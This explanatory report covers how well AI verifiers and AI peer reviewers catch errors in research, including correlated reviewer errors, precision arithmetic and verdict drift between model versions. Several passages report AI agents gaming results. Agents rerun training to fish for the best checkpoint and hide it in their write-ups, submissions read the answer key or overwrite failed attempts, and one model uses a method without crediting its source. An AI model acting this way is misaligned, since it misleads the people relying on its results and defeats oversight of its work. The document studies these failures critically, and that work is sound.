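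Eight reviewers whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 2.6, independent reviewers. Twenty are equivalent to about 3.0, and no number of them can be equivalent to more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

The formula assumes a plain average, equal variances and the same correlation for every pair of reviewers. It covers only errors that vary from paper to paper. If all eight reviewers score every paper one point too high, their average is also one point too high, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ doesn't reflect that. The correlation $r$ has to be between the reviewers' errors, not their scores, which should be correlated anyway because some papers are better than others.

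In *Second Opinions or Echoes*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) measured a real panel of this size. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. They compared the results with what human reviewers had written and decided at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, the discussion among reviewers, and the decision by the area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection.

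Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as closely as other humans did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Even their pooled reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

The models' correlation was not necessarily 0.3, even though the range of 2.4 to 3.0 includes the formula's 2.6. The formula counts independent reviewers as good as the panel's own members, whereas human reviewers make correlated errors too and may be better or worse than a single model.

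According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the models' ratings moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues also found that the shared errors persisted through the rebuttal and the area chair's decision.

Some of the harm came from the reviews given to the decision-makers, nine AI systems acting as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected after they read the AI reviews, but a majority recommended rejecting it after reading the human reviews. Their agreement was weak evidence in that case because all nine relied on the same reviews.

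Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging the models from conforming. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores, though a remedy could have done one without the other. For instance, adding noise to the scores would make a panel's judgments less correlated but no better.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper that compares human and AI reviews from the ICLR 2026 conference, describes a "hivemind effect" in which AI reviewers agree too much with one another, both about a single paper and across papers.

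### When the human reviewers may be wrong

These peer-review results all measure how far models depart from human judgment, not from the truth. If the human reviewers underrate a paper and eight models rate it correctly, the models will all seem to err in the same direction. Some of the correlation that Wei and colleagues measured could therefore come from models being right about the same papers.

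The count of missed weaknesses has a similar problem. As Newsroom America notes, its main version gives the models no credit for concerns that only they raised. Human reviewers also raise some weaknesses that aren't real, and omitting one of those isn't an error. But *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), which labels human reviewers' opinions as correct or incorrect, found that reviews by several strong models, including GPT-5.2, resembled the incorrect opinions more than other human reviewers' reviews did.

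*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) concludes that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts "by every measure we could construct". If this is right, human reviews are a doubtful standard for judging AI ones. But better reviews wouldn't make a panel of AI reviewers independent. Eight excellent reviews can all miss the same problem, and the eighth then adds little to the first.

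A cleaner test uses errors that researchers inserted deliberately, so nobody disputes that they are errors. If the models miss the same inserted error, it can't be because they were right.

### What an imperfect second opinion is worth

A verifier doesn't have to be independent to be useful. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, using both still cuts the share of missed errors from 20% to 12%.

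In Knight and Leveson's experiment, having three programs vote removed more than nine-tenths of the failures, even though the programs did not fail independently. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a voting group of three on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the individual rates imply that a group would have failed on about one. Knight and Leveson had written in 1986 that their result didn't mean that N-version programming never works.

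Other experiments in the reply show how much the benefit of voting varies. A NASA-led study of 20 programs also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, but voting still reduced the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. In another experiment, individual programs failed on 27% of inputs, and groups of three that voted failed on 20%. Those inputs may have been unusually hard, but a majority vote helps less when each voter is often wrong.

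However, one valid objection with evidence is enough, even if it wouldn't win a vote. A panel of verifiers should therefore pool its findings before anyone averages its scores, because scores can hide what the reviewers noticed. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a test in which five numbers in a paper's text contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, though some may have done so only in the summary. The five errors still lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the three reviewing models, that drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

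Reviewers that agree on most things can still differ on important points. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. According to one of them, only one reviewer, an AI, questioned a contradiction about whether a device had a protective coating.

There is a good case for adding a verifier, but its approval isn't independent confirmation if it shares the agent's mistakes. Suppose 20% of an agent's claims are wrong, and a verifier approves 90% of the correct ones. If it also approves 20% of the wrong claims, an approved claim has about a 5% chance of being wrong. If it shares enough of the agent's mistakes to approve 60% of the wrong claims, that chance is about 14%. Approval lowers the chance of error in both cases, but a reader who assumes 5% when the true figure is 14% underestimates the risk by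 almost two-thirds.

Developers can measure whether reviewers miss errors independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for software that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently. Verifiers miss errors far more often than such software fails, so testing their independence is practical. If two reviewers each miss about 20 of 100 known errors and their misses are independent, both should miss about four of the same errors. A dozen shared misses would be a clear warning that the reviewers are not independent.

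In actual use, when nobody knows the errors in advance, disagreement between reviewers is an obvious sign that a claim needs a closer look, but it can't be the only one because reviewers who share an error won't disagree about it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used three judges from different model families to decide whether a review had found a planted error, and gave them the full paper if the first round was inconclusive. The first round was inconclusive for 34.9% of the planted errors, more often because the judges were unsure than because they disagreed. Providing the paper only when the judges disagreed would have left most of those cases without the extra evidence.

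## How many errors verifiers find in long research reports

The harm from shared errors depends on how many errors verifiers miss, and recall figures from 2026 vary widely. One verifier found 99% of the errors in a set of economics papers, while another found under 3% of those in a set of astrophysics papers. The two verifiers used different models and were tested on different errors, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

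A reviewer also has to decide whether an error matters and whether the work as a whole is good enough to rely on. Those judgments can't be checked against an answer key, and the evidence on how well models make them is more mixed.

### Papers with a single error

Between January and April 2026, the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project generated 1,000 economics papers with AI. Each paper estimates how a policy, such as a tax or subsidy, affected some outcome. Paying economists to review them all would have cost too much, so *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI verifiers could review them instead.

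The benchmark is based on a codebook of the errors a research paper can contain, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). A paper might claim, for example, that it used data from the US Census Bureau, ran a certain kind of regression and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A good verifier should report any part of that claim that is false. The benchmark measures what share of the errors covered by the codebook a verifier reports.

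The first reasoning models, released about eighteen months before the study, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to find 99%. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% figure applies to papers with one error each. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper contains several errors, as agents' papers often do. They tested this on 18 of their 80 verifier configurations, and those 18 did not include every new model, so the size of the drop for the latest verifiers is uncertain. Even without any drop, a verifier that independently misses one error in six would find every error in only 40% of papers with five.

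The figure also covers only the kinds of error listed in the codebook, so catching or missing any other kind doesn't affect it. The codebook is at version 0.92, and its creators expect it to change.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the verifier's confidence scores too poorly calibrated to decide when a paper doesn't need human review. If the scores were well calibrated, about 95% of the judgments made with 95% confidence would be right. A project could then tolerate some missed errors, because it could use the scores to find the papers where errors were likely to be missed and send only those to an economist.

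To measure precision, the researchers had an expert judge whether the findings of Codex 5.5 were valid. Codex 5.5 had the highest recall when they chose a model for this test, but the 99% recall came from a newer model, so the two results don't describe the same verifier.

### What a flag is worth

A verifier can have high recall and still raise mostly false flags. Suppose 10 of a report's 100 claims are wrong, and the verifier flags 80% of the wrong claims (its recall) and 10% of the correct ones. It then raises 17 flags, 8 on wrong claims and 9 on correct ones, for a precision of 47%. It misses the other 2 errors.

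In general, if $p$ is the share of claims that are wrong, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-rejection rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

The numerator is the share of all claims that are wrong and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all claims that are correct but flagged. The table shows how the result changes with each of the three inputs.

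| Wrong claims per 100 | Recall | False-rejection rate | Real errors flagged | False flags | Precision | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 10% | 8 | 9 | 47% | 2 |
| 10 | 99% | 10% | 9.9 | 9 | 52% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 80% | 2% | 8 | 1.8 | 82% | 2 |
| 25 | 80% | 10% | 20 | 7.5 | 73% | 5 |
| 2 | 80% | 10% | 1.6 | 9.8 | 14% | 0.4 |

Raising recall from 80% to 99% removes nearly all missed errors but barely improves precision. Most of the false flags come from the 90 correct claims, so only a lower false-rejection rate removes them.

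Precision also depends on how many of the report's claims are wrong. With the same verifier, about three in four flags are correct when a quarter of the claims are wrong, but only about one in seven are correct when 2% are wrong. If research agents become more careful and their verifiers stay the same, a larger share of the flags will be false.

Whether 47% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. A person who checks all 17 flagged claims finds eight errors without reading the other 83 closely. Of those 83, 2.4% are wrong, compared with 10% of all 100 claims. A pipeline that deletes every flagged claim removes nine correct claims along with the eight wrong ones.

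### 357 errors in 30 real papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* measured both missed errors and false alarms on 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. An AI model made three altered copies of each paper and planted four errors in each copy: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. For example, a subtle mathematical error flips the sign of a minor term, and a blatant numerical error makes percentages add up to more than 100. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total.

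Twelve systems reviewed the papers. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a journal referee's report, and the detailed prompt was 978 lines long. The table shows the percentage of errors that some of the systems found in the astrophysics papers.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |
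| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools, detailed prompt | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
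| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |

The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The detailed prompt tripled Gemini's recall but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's, so a prompt tuned on one model may not help another.

Tools helped where they supplied something the model lacked. Claude found more of the wrong numbers and equations when it could write and run short programs. Skepthical, a system the study's researchers built from several companies' models, must retrieve and read the cited papers. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, where Skepthical found 53% of the citation errors and three systems that weren't required to retrieve papers found 58% to 60%. The models' knowledge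 of the machine learning literature seems better, so opening the sources helps a verifier most in fields where the model's knowledge is poor.

Two small open-weight models trained specially for review did worse than strong general models. Both were trained on machine-learning papers, and they found at most 2.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning.

To count false alarms, the researchers also had every system review an unaltered copy of each paper. Published preprints can contain real mistakes, so the researchers counted an objection as a false positive only if it failed a check. They checked the clear objections by running a calculation, using computer algebra or asking other models to consult the paper. This is fairer than the scoring in Song's experiments, where any finding that matched no planted error counted against the reviewer.

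False-positive rates were below 10% for most systems, and objections to mathematics were the main source of false positives. These rates can't be used as $f$ in the formula for precision, because the check covers only the reviewers' objections and leaves out the correct claims they did not object to.

### Why planted errors may be easier to find

A planted error changes one passage and leaves the rest of the paper as it was. If somebody changed 74.0 to 47.0 in the abstract of the invented 24-run report, a reader could find the error by comparing the abstract with the results table, which would still give 74.0. The agent's own mistake in that report, averaging only eight of 12 runs, happened before it started writing. The abstract, table and conclusion therefore all agree, and comparing parts of the report can't reveal the mistake.

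Natural errors have also survived the author's own checks, which may already have removed the mistakes that are easiest to catch, whereas planted errors are added after those checks.

Researchers who plant errors also need to be sure that each one is an error and know exactly where it is. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* uses only objective faults that can be located in the text, and its software rejected any edit that failed an automatic test. These requirements exclude many of the doubts a good referee would raise, such as a conclusion slightly broader than the evidence or an experiment that needed another control. The paper warns that its mix of errors may differ from the mix that occurs naturally.

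Some of the bias runs in the other direction, because harmless omissions also lower measured recall. The subtle general errors, 30 of the 357, include typos, which a referee may notice but not think worth reporting.

Serious errors, though, are probably harder to find when agents make them unprompted than when someone plants them. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 64% of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in agents' papers, while the older Opus 4.7, with tools, found 91% of the planted numerical errors in astrophysics. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

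### Turning criticisms into scripts

In *A Society of AI Scientists* (Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), 936 agents run by 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing 936 studies, reviewing one another's work and founding a journal. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that the journal's referees, which read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

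The referees objected to 69% of the broken drafts and 63% of the corrected ones, so they look close to useless for telling the two apart. Their 69% recall would seem respectable without the results for the corrected drafts. Of their 21 objections across all 32 versions, 11 were to drafts that were still broken.

Whether the other ten were false flags depends on what the referee is supposed to judge. The revisions disclosed the limitation but didn't remove it, so an objection to it still described a real weakness in the study. In the 24-run case, a report that discloses the four crashed runs still rests on eight scores for the new method, but its readers know that and can discount the gain. A referee that objects equally to both versions gives an agent no reason to disclose the limitation.

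A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data the agents had deposited, which human journals rarely have time to do.

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline conclusion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 | 49% |
| Minor | 120 | 24 | 20% |

Major criticisms were about two and a half times as likely as minor ones to overturn the headline, so the labels are somewhat informative. But following up only the major criticisms would have missed 24 of the 101 that overturned a headline, and about half of the major criticisms did not overturn one. A criticism that didn't overturn the headline may still have been correct, for instance if it made an effect smaller without removing it. The counts are of criticisms, not studies, and several may apply to the same study.

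Testing a criticism with an experiment shows how serious it is, so the reader doesn't have to rely on the referee's opinion. This worked here because most of the experiments used small open-weight models, which take little compute to rerun. For a study that needs months of laboratory work, the reader may have only the referee's severity label.

Maier reports that, while the referee panel was unavailable, the journal's agent editor also read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found that each had code that didn't match its claims. One submission's program looked up the answer key, and another's script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, an agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically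 significant.

The agents were much worse at interpreting the numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect exists. This is an error of inference, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. An abstract can make this error even if all its numbers are right.

### Choosing the better proposal

Judging whether research is important is harder to test, because experts disagree about it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model. At first, when two researchers compared the same two proposals, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% among the judgments they then held with strong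 confidence.

Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with the label on these 92 pairs 77% of the time. They then asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each pair.

Claude Fable 5 matched the label on 60% of the 92 pairs, just above the range expected from guessing. No other model did measurably better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

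Some of the failures were unrelated to the merits of the research. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though their instructions included the rubric that told the human researchers not to do this. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs where both proposals answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the models judged only about three more pairs correctly.

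The human labels have weaknesses too. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the published schedule of 90 minutes' reading and 60 minutes' discussion per 15 proposals. The commenter doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion, and noted that the models spent little effort as well. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a low score shows that a model disagrees with experienced researchers, who may sometimes be wrong themselves.

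Models do better when they can use experimental results to correct their mistakes. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designs an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. The score is the compute the best human attempt needed divided by the compute the model needed to do equally well. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it needed less than half as much compute as the best human attempt, although with eight tasks the uncertainty runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

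The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Sherburn gives the model a problem and a measure of success, so it learns from each experiment whether its last idea worked. Baig and colleagues ask which problem is worth the effort, and the model gets no feedback. A verifier that can rerun an analysis has feedback much like that in Sherburn's task when it checks a result, but not when it judges whether the result matters.

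Ordinary research work also calls for this kind of judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The models preferred their own output to better work by people and had trouble picking out the key findings. A verifier with that second weakness could list every fault in a report without noticing which one undermines it.

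### Rejecting everything

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* seems at first to show that AI reviewers have good judgment. Agents had six days and $3,000 of model usage to answer each of two research questions taken from papers that were not yet public. The papers' original authors graded the results like conference submissions and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

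The agents were told to get AI reviews as they worked, from a subagent and from outside tools. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the self-review never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders found later. These reviews were far stricter than the self-checking that Lee and colleagues observed, in which agents approved papers that missed their requirements. But the agents made poor use of the criticism, mostly adding caveats to their existing findings and continuing in the same direction.

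Still, a reviewer that rejects every paper would have given the same verdicts, because neither paper deserved to be accepted. This reviewer's list of specific faults is better evidence of its judgment than the verdicts are. Testing whether its verdicts distinguish good papers from bad ones would require giving it good papers as well.

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), twenty models rated papers that had won awards at major conferences on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 count as favoring acceptance. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 1 or a 2 to 16 of the 20 award papers it didn't recognize, and GPT-6 Astra to 18 of 20. The same two models rated 23 of 24 ordinary conference submissions a 2, so a reader can learn almost nothing about a paper from a 2 given by either model.

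The models could separate accepted from rejected papers better than their ratings suggested. On papers whose decisions were already public, the ratings of the two GPT models did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.51. When Guo asked the same models where each paper ranked among all submissions, their AUROCs rose to 0.66 and 0.72. Gemini 4 Argon's rose from 0.84 to 0.92. A developer who wants to know which of several reports most needs attention should probably ask a verifier to rank them rather than pass or fail each one.

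### Verdicts that change with the model version

Even when one model's verdict is informative, the same verdict from its successor may not mean the same thing. Guo gave successive versions of Claude Opus the same instructions and the same ICLR 2027 submissions to review. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favored accepting 82% of the main sample, while Opus 5.5, released in September, favored accepting 12%. Human reviewers gave ratings on the accepting side in 31% of cases.

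Larger random samples showed the same pattern. The share of favorable verdicts fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 on 183 papers, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini on 60 papers. No paper's verdict improved. The Opus models still disagreed after being told that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions. Opus 4.6 then favored 92% of the papers, while Opus 5.5 still favored 12%.

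The newer model could be harsher because it finds more faults or because it judges the same faults more severely. To separate these, Guo removed the scores from each version's reviews and had both versions rate the remaining criticisms without seeing the paper. Replacing the older Opus's criticisms with the newer one's lowered the favorable share by 35 percentage points, averaged across both raters, so much of the change comes from the content of the criticisms.

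The newer reviews also listed more weaknesses. After all the reviews were rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 had a median of 27 per paper and those from Opus 4.6 had 12. GPT-6.1 Sol compared the weaknesses with the text of 30 papers. The text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and contradicted 5%. For Opus 4.6, it supported 87% and contradicted 8%. The longer list made the same paper look worse, but a reviewer who looks hard enough can find 27 weaknesses in almost any paper. A criticism can also be accurate without changing the paper's conclusion, and this comparison tested only accuracy.

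Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 agreed much more on which papers were stronger than on how many to judge favorably. Their rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, while their favorable shares differed by 44 points. The rankings may even match human opinion as well as another human's rating would. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human, though the uncertainty range just includes no difference. Matching a human reviewer is a low bar, because reviewers often disagree with each other. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

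Guo concludes that anyone who sets a threshold on AI scores must recheck it against human decisions for each new version of the AI. Otherwise, a research pipeline that accepts reports above a fixed score would start rejecting most reports after a routine upgrade, even if the research hadn't changed.

The wording of a report can also affect its score. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 conference papers in a confident style and in a cautious one without changing the scientific content. AI reviewers consistently favored the confident versions. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging words per thousand, compared with 1.5 in the originals, so part of the effect may be a penalty for excessive hedging. Either way, training an agent on such scores could teach it to drop qualifications, including ones its readers need.

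### AI reviews against those of paid experts

The strongest result in favor of AI reviewers comes from King and Worthington. They used 124 papers that academics had submitted to a Harvard service for comments before sending them to a journal. The service had paid experts for 134 reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high in quality. In one condition, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers with the experts' guidelines and no tools. In another, it had its own instructions and web search.

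GPT-5.5 judged which review of each paper was better, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews were rated better on every criterion. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. Because an AI judge may prefer AI prose, King and Worthington also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and checked the claims in the reviews against the manuscripts.

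Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. In another study, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were written by AI. The studies differ in their models, instructions and quality of human reviewers, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

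The Harvard result is compatible with the unreliable verdicts Guo measured, because the service told its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper was good enough for a particular journal. It asked them to be thorough and to help the author revise, which suits a model that can list 27 mostly accurate weaknesses. A low rate of incorrect claims is good evidence of precision, but recall is unknown because nobody knew how many errors the 124 papers contained. King and Worthington also did not measure whether acting on the advice improved the papers.

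## What cannot be judged from the finished report

A reviewer that never makes an incorrect claim can still miss a fault, because some faults leave no trace in the report. Waks and Glocker show this with two studies, here called A and B, whose files are identical. Both lack a certain result file, say the scores on a second test set. Study A's approved plan required that file to support its conclusion, while study B's plan made it optional. Only study A broke its plan, but a reviewer can't tell that from the files alone.

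This reviewer has to treat the two studies alike. If it follows a fixed rule, it gives both the same verdict. If its verdicts involve chance, as a language model's often do, suppose it flags these files with probability $q$. It then catches study A with probability $q$, but it also wrongly flags study B with probability $q$. If the two kinds of study are equally common, its expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

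No value of $q$ helps, and neither does a better model, because the calculation holds for a reviewer of any ability. A reviewer that knows most plans require such a file could guess right more than half the time, but it still couldn't tell study A from study B. Waks and Glocker point out that the reviewer may do best to abstain.

The argument covers only mismatches between the files and something outside them. It does not cover the claim "across datasets" in the invented 24-run report, because a careful reader can see that the same report names a single dataset. The argument also concerns only whether a study followed its plan, which does not determine whether its conclusion is true.

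### Eight sound studies and eight altered ones

Waks and Glocker also tested which faults models notice without the approved plan. They wrote eight small packages of files from machine-learning studies and made a copy of each with one fault added. Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged all 16 packages, each in a fresh session. A model could report a defect, call the package clean or abstain.

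Some of the faults involve a digest, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file.

| Fault in the altered study | Models that flagged it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Digests show that the approved configuration and the one that ran differ | 18 |
| The compared methods had unequal training budgets | 17 |
| The study claims external validity from internal evidence | 17 |
| The list of files for reconstructing the study is incomplete | 17 |
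| The work that ran differs from the approved work | 16 |
| A result file doesn't match its recorded digest | 16 |
| The study doesn't declare how it split the data | 2 |
| A required result is missing | 1 |

Nearly every model caught the six faults that appear as contradictions within the package, but hardly any caught the two where something is missing from it.

The models never called an altered study clean. In 144 judgments of altered studies, they reported a defect 104 times, abstained 32 times and gave no usable answer 8 times. On the sound studies, they gave 74 clean verdicts and one false alarm, abstained 63 times and gave no usable answer 6 times. So 178 of their 179 verdicts were right, but they reached a verdict in only 62% of cases. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after an abstention, because a pipeline that releases every unflagged report treats abstentions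 as approvals.

More capable models did not catch more of the missing items. Thirteen of the 18 models flagged exactly six altered studies, and the counts imply that at least 12 of those 13 flagged the six with visible contradictions. The 13 include the old GPT-4.1 and the much newer Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 cleared seven of the eight sound studies while GPT-4.1 cleared only one.

This fits the argument about identical files, but it doesn't prove that the missing plan caused the misses. The instructions may have contributed. The models had been instructed to look for undeclared data splits and missing results, but also to abstain when a package held too little information, because "absence of evidence is not evidence of a defect". A model that noticed the missing split could have followed either instruction.

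The packages also contained more than a finished report would. Some included fields from the approval record, such as digests, so a model could compare what someone had approved with what ran. The result of 18 out of 18 in the first row is therefore partly evidence for giving a verifier the record.

Waks and Glocker wrote the cases and labels themselves, and the 288 judgments are repeated readings of only eight pairs. For comparison, they ran a conventional program that blocked all eight altered studies and passed all eight sound ones. But the program had the approved plan and a rule for the specific fault in each pair, while the models had neither. They propose giving the program and the models the same facts, which would show whether the program's advantage comes from its information or its method.

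### How four missing runs reverse a result

In the 24-run case, a reviewer with only the report can confirm the 2.1-point gain but would need the plan and the scores to see that four runs are missing.

How much this matters depends on how the missing runs count. Suppose each crashed run had saved checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, and the last checkpoint of each scored 65.0. With those scores included, the new method's average is

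$$\frac{8 \times 74.0 + 4 \times 65.0}{12} = 71.0$$

The gain of 2.1 points becomes a loss of 0.9. Other rules give other answers.

| Rule for the four crashed runs | New method's average | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 74.0 | +2.1 |
| Give each the baseline's average of 71.9 | 73.3 | +1.4 |
| Use each run's last checkpoint, 65.0 | 71.0 | −0.9 |
| Count each as zero | 49.3 | −22.6 |

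The loss of 0.9 isn't the true result either, because a run that crashed partway had less training than the others and would probably have done better than its last checkpoint. If a faulty machine caused the crashes, rerunning the four jobs is the best remedy. If the new method crashes because it needs too much memory, leaving those runs out makes the method look better than it is, and anyone who wants to use it should know how often it fails.

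An agent that chooses how to average the scores after seeing them can choose the result, so the plan should state the averaging rule. Waks and Glocker require a study to account for all 24 planned runs, including the failures, and to calculate its averages by a rule declared in advance. That rule doesn't have to divide every average by the number of planned runs. A repeat of a crashed run counts as another attempt at the same planned run. In one of their audits, a study with four planned jobs needed two retries and still counted four jobs.

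If the plan has no rule for counting crashed runs, the verifier shouldn't invent one and declare the gain false. It can report that the sign of the result depends on how those runs are counted, which readers can't tell from the report.

### Reporting the best of many runs

An agent can also distort a result by running more experiments than it reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI. Two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new post-training method for a language model. Owen and Bye compared the agents' results with those of a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

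When the agents struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, they then submitted the best result for each dataset.

Reporting only the best run can make a useless method look good because scores vary randomly from run to run. Suppose a method has no effect, but any single run has a 10% chance of beating the baseline by two points by luck. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs does so is $1 - 0.9^n$, which is 65% for ten runs and 88% for twenty. Picking the best run separately for each dataset repeats this selection, and the scores in the final table may come from different trained models.

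On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human paper's improvement. That figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye excluded the out-of-scope gains and allowed for the method's slower training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

The agents' transcripts show that both recognized the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

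This is the best objection to withholding an agent's reasoning. The fault was stated plainly in the transcript, and a verifier that isn't allowed to read the transcript has to find the fault some other way.

In this case the verifier can use the run log instead, which would list every rerun. Repeating an experiment is good practice if the agent reports the average of all the runs, but misleading if it reports only the best. The verifier can tell which the agent did by comparing the reported score with all the logged ones. The note adds the agent's purpose, which matters for deciding how much to trust the agent but doesn't change the average.

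The notes matter more for claims of novelty. Both write-ups barely acknowledged existing work, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had based their methods on it. The source of an idea doesn't appear in any result file, though a verifier that searches the literature may still find the older method. A log of commands can sometimes help too. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the human paper in training, derived its method from a partial version of the paper's technique without mentioning it. It had searched the starting code for the technique's abbreviation, and the log would include that search.

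In other cases, the software around an agent causes the fault, so the agent's notes may not show it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* examined how two open-source research systems choose which experiments to report. The researchers took five candidate experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Both systems favored candidates with strong test scores even when the other results were weak. This is a form of selecting on the test set, which researchers are supposed to reserve for one final measurement.

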